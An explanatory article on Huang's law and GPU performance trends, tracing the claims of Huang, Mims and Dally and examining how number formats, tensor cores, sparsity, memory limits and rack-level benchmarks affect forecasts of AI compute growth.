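# Huang's law and GPU performance trends in AI compute forecasting

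## What Huang's law says and where the name came from

Huang's law is the claim that graphics processors, the chips that do most of the computing for artificial intelligence (AI), gain speed on AI work faster than Moore's law implies. The name comes from Jensen Huang, co-founder and chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, who spoke of "a new law" at the company's GPU Technology Conference (GTC) in March 2018. Anyone forecasting how much computing power AI developers will have in five or ten years needs a growth rate for chips, and Huang's law is probably the best-known candidate. But Huang, the journalists who spread the name and Nvidia's chief scientist have attached different numbers to it, based on different kinds of work. Over a decade, the fastest common reading implies about thirty times as much growth as the slowest.

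### What a GPU does and what Moore's law counts

Engineers first built the graphics processing unit (GPU) to draw images. A screen has millions of pixels, and each can be calculated almost independently of the others, so a GPU contains thousands of simple arithmetic units that work in parallel. A central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose chip in every computer, has fewer, more complex units and finishes a single long sequence of steps faster. Neural networks, the programs behind modern AI, suit the GPU because most of their computation is matrix multiplication, in which each entry of the result is a separate sum of products.

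The usual unit of computing speed is FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, where an operation is an addition or multiplication of two numbers with a movable decimal point. Multiplying two matrices of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns takes about two billion operations, because each of the million entries in the result requires about a thousand multiplications and a thousand additions. Kirk (2017) rated Nvidia's Volta GPU at 120 trillion FLOP/s in *A New Computing Era*, a set of company slides. At that speed, the matrix multiplication would take about 17 millionths of a second, but the rating is the chip's theoretical peak, and real programs run slower.

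Moore's law, by contrast, is about the number of transistors (the tiny switches that make up a chip), not speed. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed in 1965 that this number was doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed the period to two years. *Quote of the day by Intel co-founder Gordon Moore* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) gives the wording as "Approximately double every 24 months".

For about thirty years the distinction hardly mattered because of Dennard scaling, a rule that Robert Dennard of IBM and colleagues set out in 1974. If every dimension of a transistor and its voltage shrink by a factor of k, it can switch k times as fast. Its power draw is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared times switching frequency. Capacitance falls by a factor of k, voltage squared falls by k², and frequency rises by k, so power falls by k². Since k² times as many transistors fit into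 the same area, the heat per square millimetre does not change. Each generation of chips therefore had more and faster transistors without running hotter.

This ended around 2006, according to The Chip Letter, a newsletter about the semiconductor industry. The chip designer Arm says on its newsroom blog that this happened because operating voltages stopped falling in step with transistor dimensions. If voltage is held constant in the calculation above, power per transistor no longer falls, so k² times as many transistors, switching k times as fast, give off k² times the heat in the same area. Designers had to stop raising clock speeds at the old pace. Transistor counts kept climbing, but Kirk's slides show that speed on single-threaded programs, which do one thing at a time, went from growing 1.5 times a year to 1.1 times. More transistors still helped chips that could use them in parallel,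 which created an opportunity for GPUs.

### The 2018 keynote

Huang argued at GTC that GPUs had escaped the slowdown and were following "a supercharged law." According to the transcript in The Chip Letter, he cited a 25-fold speed-up in five years, compared with tenfold under Moore's law.

Huang's figure of 25 times referred to molecular dynamics simulations, not to AI. These simulations compute step by step how the atoms in a protein or a liquid move. In its slides recapping the conference, NVIDIA (2018) listed the eight scientific codes behind the chart, including Amber, LAMMPS and NAMD for molecular dynamics and others for particle physics and the spread of seismic waves. The measurements covered whole applications, so better software counted towards the gain along with better chips, as Nvidia intended. Its slides describe a law that begins with the GPU and continues through system design,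 system software and algorithms to the finished application.

Fudzilla's *Move over Moore's Law* (2018) reported an AI example from Huang. Training AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, took six days on two of Nvidia's GTX 580 cards. The company's new DGX-2 server did it in 18 minutes, which is 480 times as fast, and Huang rounded this up to 500. But the DGX-2 holds 16 GPUs, so the gain per GPU is about 60 times, which is still a doubling roughly every year over the six years from 2012. The server sold for $399,000, and a commenter on the technology forum Slashdot complained that it was also 500 times as expensive as the two old cards. None of the well-known statements of Huang's law includes a price.

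Huang credited Moore's law with a tenfold gain in five years, which assumes doubling every 18 months. This popular variant also appears in the blurb for *Why Huang's Law Is the New Moore's Law*, a podcast episode from The Wall Street Journal. The textbook version, doubling every two years, gives 2 to the power 2.5, or 5.7 times. Huang's figure therefore made Nvidia's gain look smaller, because 25 is two and a half times ten but more than four times 5.7. Both comparisons set the speed of programs against a rule about counting transistors, so they work only if one treats Moore's law, as Huang did, as shorthand for the speed that people had come to expect.

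### How the name spread and the numbers changed

The name "Huang's law" came from Tekla Perry, writing in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, and not from Huang himself. On 2 April 2018, a Slashdot notice of that article, *Move Over Moore's Law, Make Way For Huang's Law* (Perry, 2018), gave the 25-times figure and Huang's view that advances in architecture, interconnects, memory and algorithms should count as well as those in circuits. A day later, Fudzilla doubted that the name would catch on.

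It caught on in September 2020, when Christopher Mims devoted a Wall Street Journal column to it. Climateer Investing's *Huang's Law Is the New Moore's Law* (2020) reprints most of the text. Mims made it a law about "silicon chips that power artificial intelligence" in general, including those in phones. His evidence came mostly from Nvidia and its customers. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, supplied the central figure, a 317-fold rise in the performance of the company's chips on "an important class of AI calculations" between November 2012 and May 2020. A co-founder of TuSimple, a self-driving truck start-up whose onboard computer had to run on no more than 5 kilowatts, told Mims that performance on its Nvidia systems was doubling every year.

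The 317 is a different kind of number from the 25. It is the ratio of two chips' peak ratings for inference, which means running a trained model rather than training it. The slides for *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023), a talk at the Hot Chips engineering conference on 29 August 2023, chart these single-chip ratings. The series starts with the K20X of 2012 at 3.94 trillion operations per second and reaches 1,248 trillion with the A100 of 2020. No application was timed, and the two chips do not perform the same kind of arithmetic. For the 2023 talk, Dally added the H100, at 4,000 trillion operations per second, and the heading became "1000X in 10 years".

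Writers disagree about who coined the name. HotHardware's *Advancing AI And ‘Huang’s Law’* credits Mims, who wrote "I call it Huang's Law", and the Journal's own summary, reproduced in Lifeboat Foundation's *Huang’s Law Is the New Moore’s Law* (2020), says "which we named for the CEO of Nvidia". A later HotHardware article, *You've Heard Of Moore's Law For CPUs*, says Dally proposed the law at Hot Chips in 2023. Nvidia's account, in Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law* (2023), is that IEEE Spectrum came first and the Journal made the name popular. The dates support Nvidia's account, since Ramsundar's *The Advent of Huang's Law* (2018) credited the term to IEEE Spectrum in April 2018, more than two years before Mims's column.

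### Turning the claims into rates

Gains over five, seven and a half and ten years are hard to compare by eye. The remedy is to turn each into a doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double if it grows at a constant rate. If a quantity doubles every T years, then after t years it has grown by a factor G = 2^(t/T). Taking logarithms and solving for T gives

T = t ln 2 / ln G

and the growth factor per year is G^(1/t). For Huang's 25 times in five years, T is 5 × 0.693 / 3.219, or 1.08 years, which is about 13 months.

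| Claim | What it refers to | Gain | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's law, two-year form | Transistors on a chip | 5.7 times in 5 years | 1.41 times | 2.0 years |
| Moore's law as Huang put it in 2018 | Computing speed | 10 times in 5 years | 1.58 times | 1.5 years |
| Huang's keynote, 2018 | Scientific simulations | 25 times in 5 years | 1.90 times | 1.08 years |
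| Dally's figure in Mims's column, 2020 | Peak AI inference, one chip | 317 times in 7.5 years | 2.16 times | 0.90 years |
| Dally's Hot Chips talk, 2023 | Peak AI inference, one chip | 1,000 times in 10 years | 2.00 times | 1.00 years |

The three Nvidia claims imply surprisingly similar doubling times, even though one is about simulating molecules and the other two are about chip ratings. The similarity is partly luck, and the second decimal place is not very reliable. The Chip Letter spreads the thousandfold gain over the 11 years from 2012 to 2023, which alone lengthens the doubling time to 1.1 years.

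Dally's two figures are also not independent. They share every chip except the last, so the thousandfold figure from 2023 adds only the step from the A100 to the H100, a gain of 3.2 times. Dally's chart labels, "317X in 8 years" and "1000X in 10 years", put two years between those chips, which makes the doubling time about 1.2 years. Counting from May 2020 to November 2022, the end of a decade that began in November 2012, gives two and a half years and a doubling time of 1.5 years. Either way, the gain falls short of doubling every year, but one chip is weak evidence of a slowdown.

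Nvidia has since claimed much larger gains for much larger systems. A video in *NVIDIA GTC 2026 Keynote with Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026) advertises "40 million times more compute in just ten years", which would mean doubling about every five months. The comparison starts with the DGX-1 of 2016, one computer with eight GPUs and 170 trillion FLOP/s, and ends with the Vera Rubin platform, a set of five kinds of rack-sized machine. A single Vera Rubin rack with 72 GPUs is rated at 3.6 billion billion FLOP/s, about 21,000 times the DGX-1. The remaining factor of nearly 2,000 must come from counting more equipment or something other than peak speed, and has little to do with how fast a chip improves.

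### A weak version and a strong one

Mims defined Huang's law as AI chips that "more than double in performance every two years". This is the weak version, which requires only faster growth than the two-year doubling in Moore's law. In the next paragraph of the column, Mims reported that the performance of Nvidia's chips had more than doubled every year, and many people have since taken that to be the law. The Chip Letter, for example, gives "more than doubles every year" as the Journal's statement of it. In *NVIDIA Chief Scientist Highlights New AI Research in GTC Keynote*, on Nvidia's blog, Merritt likewise described Huang's law as the prediction that GPUs "will double AI performance every year", and quoted Dally as expecting it to continue "for the foreseeable future". This strong version is a forecast, whereas the 317-times figure described eight past years.

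The gap between the two versions grows quickly. At the weak version's minimum rate, chip speed multiplies by 5.7 in five years and by 32 in ten. At the strong version's rate of doubling every year, it multiplies by 32 in five years and by 1,024 in ten. Evidence of a rate between these, such as chips doubling in speed every 18 months, supports the weak version but counts against the strong one.

Nvidia's own material from before the keynote falls in that range. In 2017 Kirk drew GPU computing performance as a line rising 1.5 times a year, a doubling time of 1.7 years. That is much faster than CPUs and just above the weak version's threshold of 1.41 times a year, but far below the strong version. It is also slower than Moore's law as Huang described it the following spring, because 1.5 times a year compounds to 7.6 times in five years and Huang's figure was ten.

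The Chip Letter defends a "weak form" of the law, more modest than Nvidia's forecast, in which AI hardware keeps improving faster than Moore's law but by a shrinking margin. Even this form depends on comparing chips that use different number formats. When all chips are compared using 16-bit numbers, the research group Epoch AI finds a doubling time of 2.5 years, which is too slow for either version.

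## The sources of the thousandfold gain

At Hot Chips in 2023, Dally split the thousandfold gain into four factors: 16 from simpler number formats, 12.5 from more complex instructions, 2.5 from better manufacturing and 2 from sparsity, a way of skipping multiplications by zero. The factors multiply to exactly 1,000, so at least some of them must be rounded. The chart also mixes different kinds of operations. Its axis is in 8-bit integer operations, but the first chips, the K20X and M40, have 32-bit ratings, and the P100 and V100 after them have 16-bit ratings. The chart's operations involve 8-bit numbers, which are much easier to multiply, only from 2018 onward.

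### Smaller numbers

FP32, the standard 32-bit floating-point format, uses one bit for the sign, 8 for an exponent, which sets the range of sizes, and 23 for a fraction, which sets the precision. FP16 has 5 exponent bits and 10 fraction bits. Google's 16-bit bfloat16 (BF16) keeps the 8-bit exponent of FP32, which makes it easier to switch between BF16 and FP32. INT8 stores whole numbers in 8 bits, and FP8 stores floating-point numbers in 8 bits. According to StatNano (2023), researchers found that neural networks gave equally accurate answers when many of their calculations used less precise numbers. The H100 has two FP8 formats, one with slightly more precision and one with slightly more range, and uses 8 bits only for certain parts of a large language model.

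Shorter numbers save so much energy in multiplication because the work grows with the square of the number of bits. A multiplier for b-bit numbers multiplies each bit of one number by each bit of the other, then adds up the b² partial products (Dally 2021, *Logarithmic Numbers and Asynchronous Accumulators*). Going from 32 bits to 8 cuts the number of partial products from 1,024 to 64, a factor of 16. The Dally slides show a similar drop in energy, from 3.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for a 32-bit integer multiplication to 0.2 for an 8-bit one. The work of addition grows roughly in proportion to the number of bits, and its energy falls only about threefold.

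For floating-point numbers, only the fractions go through the multiplier. The fraction has 24 bits in FP32 and 11 in FP16, including a leading 1 that the formats don't store. The square of 24/11 is 4.8, and the FP32 multiplier on the slides has 4.7 times the area of the FP16 one.

The factor of 16 matches this square law, but advertised speeds grow more slowly. On the H100, going from 16 bits to 8 doubles the peak speed instead of quadrupling it. One likely reason is data movement. In *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), the transcript of a lecture at the National University of Singapore, Dally explains that the energy needed to move a number depends only on how many bits it has. Halving the width therefore cuts the energy needed to multiply to a quarter, but only halves the energy needed to move data.

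### Matrix instructions

Before a GPU can do arithmetic, it has to fetch and decode an instruction, then fetch the numbers to work on. Dally puts this overhead at about 30 picojoules per instruction, with all energies scaled to the same older manufacturing process. The largest arithmetic instruction in the K20X's generation was the fused multiply-add, which multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The arithmetic in its 16-bit version takes 1.5 picojoules, so the overhead uses about 20 times as much energy.

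The remedy is to do more arithmetic per instruction. Nvidia first added a dot product of four pairs of numbers, and then, with the V100 in 2017, an instruction that multiplies two four-by-four matrices and adds the result to a third. This takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions. Dividing the total energy by the number of operations shows the effect:

| Instruction | Operations | Arithmetic energy | Total with overhead | Energy per operation |
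|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fused multiply-add | 2 | 1.5 pJ | 31.5 pJ | 15.8 pJ |
| Four-element dot product | 8 | 6 pJ | 36 pJ | 4.5 pJ |
| Four-by-four matrix multiply | 128 | 110 pJ | 140 pJ | 1.1 pJ |

Each operation uses about one-fourteenth as much energy, close to the claimed factor of 12.5. Nvidia calls the units that execute these matrix instructions tensor cores. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Outlines Jensen 'Huang's Law' of Computing* credits the 12.5 to the H100's Transformer Engine, which mixes 8- and 16-bit arithmetic, but the instructions on the slide all predate the H100.

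Tensor cores raise the peak speed by less than that. In Epoch AI's chip data, the V100's tensor cores are about four times as fast on FP16 numbers as its ordinary units, and the H100's are more than seven times as fast.

### Structured sparsity

A neural network's weights are the numbers that set the strength of its connections. After training, many are close to zero, and setting them to zero barely changes the output. A chip could save work by skipping the zeros, but zeros in arbitrary places make the computation irregular, and sorting out which numbers to multiply can take more work than skipping saves. Dally told the Singapore audience about years of failed attempts to exploit these zeros, including a chip design that did it in "exactly the wrong way".

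Forcing the zeros into a regular pattern worked. After training a network, developers take each group of four weights and set the two smallest in magnitude to zero. They then train the network a little more so the remaining weights can compensate. The chip stores the two surviving weights with a record of their positions, which it uses to select the matching inputs. If the weights are 0.9, 0.02, −0.6 and 0.01, it keeps 0.9 and −0.6 and multiplies them by the first and third inputs. This halves the work, but Nvidia counts the skipped operations as if the chip had performed them, so sparse peak figures are exactly twice the dense ones.

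A model without the two-of-four pattern runs at the dense speed, so the factor of two depends on whether developers prune their models. Because pruning comes after the main training run, sparse figures are a poor guide to training speed. StatNano quotes Dally saying that some networks can lose half or more of their neurons with no loss of accuracy. But the two-of-four rule is stricter than general pruning, since it removes two weights from every group of four even where three of them matter.

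### Rebuilding the figure from specification sheets

The thousandfold gain matches NVIDIA's specifications. NVIDIA lists the K20X with 2,688 arithmetic units and a peak of 3.95 trillion FLOP/s in FP32. Each unit can complete one multiply-add, or two operations, per clock cycle, so the rating implies about 735 million cycles per second. For the H100, NVIDIA lists 3,958 trillion FLOP/s in FP8 with sparsity, which is 1,002 times the K20X's FP32 peak.

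The thousandfold figure is arithmetically correct, but it compares dense FP32 with sparse FP8. Using dense figures for both chips gives a gain of about 500 times. The older figure of 317 also mixes dense and sparse numbers, since it uses the A100's sparse INT8 peak. Dally gives the chip's dense INT8 peak as 624 trillion operations per second, half the sparse peak.

In FP32, the H100 reaches only 67 trillion FLOP/s, 17 times as much as the K20X. Epoch AI dates the K20X to November 2012 and the H100 to September 2022, so FP32 performance doubled every 2.4 years on average. The remaining factor of 59 is the difference between the H100's peak in FP32 and its peak in FP8 with sparsity. Switching from FP32 on the ordinary units to TF32 on the tensor cores raises the peak 7.4 times. (TF32 is a 19-bit format with the range of FP32 and the precision of FP16.) Moving to FP16, moving to FP8 and using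 sparsity each double the peak again, for a total of 7.4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 59.

| Source of the gain | Hot Chips slide | Specification sheets |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16 | 4 |
| Matrix instructions | 12.5 | 7.4 |
| Structured sparsity | 2 | 2 |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | part of the 17 below |
| All growth in FP32 speed | no separate figure | 17 |
| Product | 1,000 | about 1,000 |

### Why the two breakdowns differ

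Number formats and instructions together account for a factor of 200 on the slide, but only about 30 on the specification sheets. The remaining factor of nearly seven appears in the growth of FP32 speed.

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as manufacturing. In the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* lecture, Dally said he judged it by performance per watt, which tripled between the "28-nanometre" process and the "4-nanometre" one, although the names suggest a factor of seven. He called the names "a little bit made up", since the spacing of the metal wires shrank by slightly less than three times. But better manufacturing also makes room for more transistors. The K20X's chip has 7.1 billion, according to NVIDIA, and PNY's *NVIDIA H100 Tensor Core GPU* gives 80 billion for the H100, 11 times as many. A reader of Tom's Hardware objected to the 2.5 on these grounds, which seems fair.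 But the 17 includes more than manufacturing, because the H100 also draws more power and has a newer design.

The more serious problem is that the factors depend on one another. Suppose halving the bit width cuts the energy used by the arithmetic to a quarter but leaves the overhead of 30 picojoules unchanged. A fused multiply-add then takes 30.4 picojoules instead of 31.5, a saving of less than 4%. A matrix instruction takes 57.5 instead of 140, a saving of about 59%. Smaller number formats therefore save little energy until matrix instructions have removed most of the overhead per operation, so there is no single correct way to divide the gain between the two.

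Both breakdowns also have distortions. The H100's FP32 speed understates what its transistors could do, because Nvidia gave much of the chip to tensor cores. The slide's factors mostly describe energy per operation, but the headline gain is in speed, which can also rise because a chip uses more power. Dally (2024) put the gain over 12 years at 5,000 times in speed but only 1,250 times in efficiency in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*.

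The choice of growth rate matters a lot for a forecaster who expects no more gains from number formats, instructions or sparsity. A factor of 2.5 in ten years means doubling every 7.6 years, compared with every 2.4 years for FP32 speed.

### Hruska's objections

In 2020 Joel Hruska of the technology site ExtremeTech argued that Huang's law did not exist. The Chip Letter quotes his three objections and replies to each.

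Hruska's main complaint was that Huang's law "can't exist independently of Moore's Law". The Chip Letter answers that the dependence is only partial, and that progress would still have been dramatic without Moore's law. It puts manufacturing's contribution at one-fortieth of the thousandfold gain, but division is misleading here because the factors multiply. On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts the same, the 2.5-fold gain from manufacturing makes up 13% of the growth, and the 11-fold increase in transistors makes up 35%. Hruska was right that Nvidia needed those transistors, since tensor cores take up space, but most of the growth came from using them differently.

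He also thought eight years of data were too few, and suggested waiting until 2030. The Chip Letter replied in 2025 that eleven years were enough to give Huang some credit. The longer record helps, but its latest step is less impressive than it looks. Dally rates Nvidia's B200 of 2024 at 20,000 trillion operations per second, five times the H100. Putting two dies (pieces of silicon) in one package doubled the figure, and a 4-bit number format, FP4, doubled it again, leaving a factor of 1.25 for everything else.

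Hruska also worried that manufacturers had been "picking low-hanging fruit" and would eventually run out. The Chip Letter largely concedes this for number formats, but points out that people have long predicted the end of Moore's law and researchers keep finding ways to extend it. Dally gave a similar answer in Singapore when an audience member doubted that the next decade could match the last. He said the step from FP32 to FP16 "was really easy" and the one after FP4 would be harder, but he still saw "room for a bunch of doublings".

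### Which gains can happen again

The gain from complex instructions is nearly used up. According to the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* transcript, overhead is down to about 11% on the GPUs Nvidia now ships. Removing all of it would save at most about 11% per operation, so complex instructions can't provide anything close to another 12.5-fold gain.

Number formats have a little more room to shrink. Halving 32 bits five times leaves a single bit, and FP4 is already three halvings down. The third halving, from eight bits to four, needed two techniques to limit the loss of accuracy. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so a format that covers the largest weights leaves wide gaps between the small values, where most weights lie. Nvidia therefore clips the outliers to a lower maximum, which causes large errors on a few weights but reduces the errors on the rest. Dally says clipping makes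 four bits almost as accurate as six. Nvidia's NVFP4 format also gives each group of 16 numbers a shared 8-bit scale factor, which brings the true size to 4.5 bits per number.

The gain from going from 8 bits to 4 is also uncertain. By the square law, it should give another factor of four, and Dally called it "almost 4x" in the lecture, but his total for number formats only doubled, from 16 to 32.

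Storing numbers as logarithms might save more energy, because a chip can then multiply them by adding their logarithms. Dally estimated in 2021 that a 6-bit logarithmic unit would need about a sixth of the energy of an 8-bit integer unit. At four bits, the worst rounding error is 9% for logarithmic numbers and 13% for floating point. Addition is harder, because the chip must first convert the logarithms back to ordinary numbers. Dally acknowledges that logarithmic numbers haven't caught on because floating point has been good enough.

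Sparsity could in principle double speeds again if networks still worked with only one weight in four, and Dally also hopes to skip zeros among the inputs. So far, the gain from sparsity has not grown beyond the factor of two it contributed with the A100 in 2020, which is also the figure in Dally's list for the B200.

Manufacturing will continue to improve performance, but slowly. NUS (2026), the university's report on the lecture, quotes Dally as seeing "diminishing returns from semiconductor scaling itself".

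### How quickly developers adopt new formats

A new format also takes years to spread among the people who train models. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) found that FP16 and BF16 each reached half of new models after about three years and became the default within five. The study covered 837 notable models released between 2008 and 2025. A language model searched technical reports and published code for the training format and found it for 272 of them. Researchers checked 194 cases by hand and found 8 errors.

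If FP8 follows the same path, it could be the standard for training by around 2028. In May 2025, when Epoch AI published the study, FP8 training was just emerging, and 4-bit training still had stability problems. The estimate may be somewhat late, because early adopters tend to be the developers of the largest models, who have recently disclosed less about their methods.

Even so, 2028 would be more than five years after the H100 brought FP8 to Nvidia's customers. The thousandfold chart covers inference and includes a new format as soon as a chip supports it. For a developer who trains in BF16, the relevant H100 figure is the dense 16-bit peak of about 990 trillion FLOP/s, which is 250 times the K20X's FP32 rating.

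## Advertised speed and usable speed

Most developers still train with 16-bit numbers, so dense 16-bit speed on tensor cores is a fair basis for comparing chips of different generations. By this measure, Nvidia's GPUs have improved quickly since 2017, but far more slowly than the yearly doubling in the strong version of Huang's law. Tests of how much text a chip can serve to users show faster gains, in some cases more than doubling every year.

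### Per package, per die and per watt

The V100 of June 2017 has a peak of about 125 trillion FLOP/s in dense FP16 on its tensor cores. Epoch AI lists Blackwell Ultra, which Nvidia released in August 2025, at 2,500 trillion. Peak speed therefore rose 20-fold in just over eight years, doubling every 1.9 years, which barely satisfies the weak version of the law.

The V100 is a single die and Blackwell Ultra is a package of two, so the speed gain per die is half the gain per package. The gain per watt is smaller still, because Nvidia rates the V100 at 300 watts and Blackwell Ultra at up to 1,400.

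| Dense FP16 speed | Gain, V100 to Blackwell Ultra | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Per package | 20 times | 1.9 years |
| Per die | 10 times | 2.5 years |
| Per watt | 4.3 times | 3.9 years |

Forecasters can count chips as either dies or packages, as long as they are consistent. Someone who estimates future supply in dies, because factories produce dies, and then multiplies by the speed of a two-die package will get double the correct total. Nvidia's naming makes this mistake easier. In 2025 it announced a rack of its next generation, Rubin, as the NVL144, after the number of dies, but by 2026 it was calling the rack NVL72, after the number of packages.

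Most of the gain per watt came before Blackwell. In Rahman (2024), *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, the H100 reaches 1.4 trillion FLOP/s per watt in BF16. Blackwell Ultra reaches about 1.8 trillion, roughly a quarter more after three years, whereas Rahman's trend of doubling every two years would have nearly tripled the H100's figure. The comparison understates Blackwell Ultra's improvement a little, because Nvidia designed the chip largely for 4-bit arithmetic. But a developer who trains in BF16 and can't get more electricity gains only about a quarter more computing speed by switching from the H100.

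### More chips in the box

Comparisons of whole machines also depend on the number of chips. In Huang's AlexNet example, the DGX-2 was 480 times as fast as two GTX 580s, but only 60 times as fast per GPU. Over the six years from 2012, that means total speed doubled every eight months, while speed per GPU doubled about once a year.

Even the 60-fold gain slightly overstates how quickly the chips improved, because the GTX 580 was not new in 2012. Epoch AI dates it to November 2010 and the DGX-2's version of the V100 to March 2018, which gives a doubling time of 1.25 years. The V100 is only about ten times as fast as the GTX 580 in FP32, but its FP16 tensor-core peak is nearly 80 times the older card's FP32 peak. Much of the 60-fold gain therefore probably came from tensor cores and lower-precision arithmetic, with some help from software.

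### Why chips run below their peak

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a program actually achieves. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) puts it at 20% to 70% for training neural networks and 5% to 20% for common supercomputing work. If utilisation stays constant, usable speed grows as fast as peak speed. If utilisation rose from 20% to 70%, usable speed would get a one-time extra gain of 3.5 times.

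Limited memory bandwidth is one major cause of low utilisation. The H100 can perform 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second but read only 3.3 trillion bytes per second from its main memory. To run at full speed, it has to perform about 300 operations for every byte it reads. Training can reach this ratio because it applies each weight to many pieces of text at once.

Generating text depends much more on memory speed. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip reads every weight involved and uses it for one multiplication and one addition. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes, so the chip performs one operation per byte and runs at about 1/300 of its peak speed. Serving many users together makes better use of the chip, because it uses each weight it reads for all of them. By this estimate, an H100 needs about 300 simultaneous requests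 before its arithmetic units, rather than its memory, limit its speed.

Each of those requests also needs its own memory. The chip stores intermediate results for all the text so far, known as the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for every new token. The cache grows with the conversation, and agents (models that work through long tasks using software tools) have very long conversations. In the test sessions described by NVIDIA (2026), the median length was about 30,000 tokens at the first response and 200,000 by the 300th. Memory capacity thus limits how many users a chip can serve, and bandwidth limits how quickly it can serve them.

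Memory improved more slowly than arithmetic on AI chips from 2010 to 2023. Across 47 chips, Epoch AI found that memory capacity and bandwidth both doubled about every four years, while FP32 speed doubled every 2.3 years. At those rates, speed grows 20-fold in a decade, while capacity and bandwidth each grow less than sixfold. Engineers call this mismatch the memory wall.

The newest chips have improved faster than that trend. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, while Blackwell Ultra has 288 gigabytes and reads 8 trillion bytes per second. Between the two chips, capacity doubled about every 1.6 years. Bandwidth doubled about every 2.3 years, roughly matching the growth in dense 16-bit speed. Both chips use high-bandwidth memory, which NVIDIA (2026) calls the "fastest, most expensive, and most contested memory tier".

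Designers also add hardware that keeps the arithmetic units supplied with data. Chen, Shan and Gao (2026) write in *AWS Challenger* that every Nvidia generation since 2017 has included a new component to fix the bottleneck exposed by the previous generation. The H100's generation gained a unit for moving blocks of data, and Blackwell gained a special memory for running sums. Peak ratings don't include any increase in utilisation from these parts.

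Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes a test that shows how much memory can affect usable speed. The storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius ran 512 coding sessions on one server with eight Blackwell Ultra GPUs. When the server used only the GPUs' own memory, 60% of its prompt-reading work was on text it had already processed. After they added a shared store for old context, it produced 3.7 times as many tokens per GPU-hour. WEKA sells such storage, so it had reason to pick a favourable case, but the GPUs and their peak ratings were the same in both runs.

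### What Nvidia's claims compare

Since 2024, Nvidia's headline figures have mostly described how much text a rack can generate. The racks are called NVL72 because fast links join 72 GPUs into one unit, whereas servers from the previous generation, Hopper (H100 and H200), join eight. GB200 racks contain Blackwell chips, and GB300 racks contain Blackwell Ultra chips.

| Date | Claimed gain | Systems compared | Workload |
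|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Up to 30 times | GB200 NVL72 and the same number of H100s | Language model inference |
| February 2026 | Up to 50 times per megawatt | GB300 NVL72 and Hopper | Inference with fast responses |
| August 2026 | Up to 15 times per megawatt | GB300 NVL72 and eight-GPU H200 servers | Coding agents, DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| August 2026 | Up to 80 times per megawatt | GB300 NVL72 and eight-GPU H200 servers | Coding agents, Kimi K3 |
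| August 2026 | Up to 30 times per megawatt | Vera Rubin NVL72 and GB300 NVL72 | Coding agents, DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| November 2026 | Over 10 times per kilowatt | Vera Rubin NVL72 and GB300 NVL72 | Agents, Kimi K3 |

All of these comparisons count a package as one GPU, so the H100s in the first comparison had half as many dies as the Blackwell chips. The 2024 claim also used different number formats, comparing FP4 on Blackwell with FP8 on Hopper, which has no 4-bit floating-point hardware. The hardware news site Wccftech credits "what we call Huang's Law" for the 2026 gains over Hopper, but concedes that the comparison is "a bit unfair" because the Hopper systems are smaller. Nvidia does not list structured sparsity among the causes of the 2026 figures.

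Software also explains some of the gain. NVIDIA reported that updates to its inference library had made GB200 racks up to five times as fast on quick-response work within four months. *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) comes from doubleAI, a company that sells software optimisation. It reports that the company's tuned software reaches three times the peak throughput of vLLM, a widely used serving program, on the same B200 chips, and beats every comparable published result for the newer GB300. An old chip running old software is therefore a poor baseline for measuring hardware progress.

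Model size matters even more. NVIDIA reports that the GB300 has a 15-fold advantage over the H200 on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, and about an 80-fold advantage on Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion. Even at four bits per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 trillion bytes, and eight H200s hold only about 1.1 trillion. The older system must therefore spread the model over several servers with slower connections between them, while the model fits easily in a GB300 rack. This probably explains much of the increase from 15 to 80.

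The claims for Rubin depend heavily on how fast each user receives text. Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, reports Nvidia's own measurements, which were awaiting outside review. The 30-fold advantage applies at 160 tokens per second per user, while the tenfold advantage reported in November used a minimum of 50. As the required speed approaches the older system's limit, that system can serve fewer users at once, so the ratio between the two systems can grow without bound. Beyond that limit, the ratio is undefined. At 152 tokens per second per user on the model GLM 5.3, SemiAnalysis has a figure for the GB300 but none for the H200.

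Nvidia expects Rubin to train large mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token, with a quarter as many GPUs as Blackwell. This fourfold gain per GPU package is smaller than the tenfold gain per megawatt that Nvidia claims for running the same kind of model. Someone forecasting the size of training runs should start from the fourfold figure.

### Independent benchmarks

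SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, runs the InferenceX benchmark. *About InferenceX* explains that static benchmarks soon go out of date and that manufacturers often submit software built specially for them, so SemiAnalysis repeats its tests as software and models change. Its AgentX test replays recorded sessions of coding agents. SemiAnalysis says that serving agents is "inherently a systems problem" because the system has to store old context and move it between chips.

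The gain from a newer chip can be small when the systems are alike. On GLM 5.3 at 135 tokens per second per user, SemiAnalysis measured 14,234 tokens per second per chip on a GB200 rack and 16,586 on a GB300 rack. Both racks link 72 GPUs, and the chips came out about 14 months apart. The GB300 was 17% faster, far short of doubling every year, and the GB200 was 7% cheaper per token. This comparison covers only one model at one speed, and the GB300's Blackwell Ultra chip was a mid-generation update.

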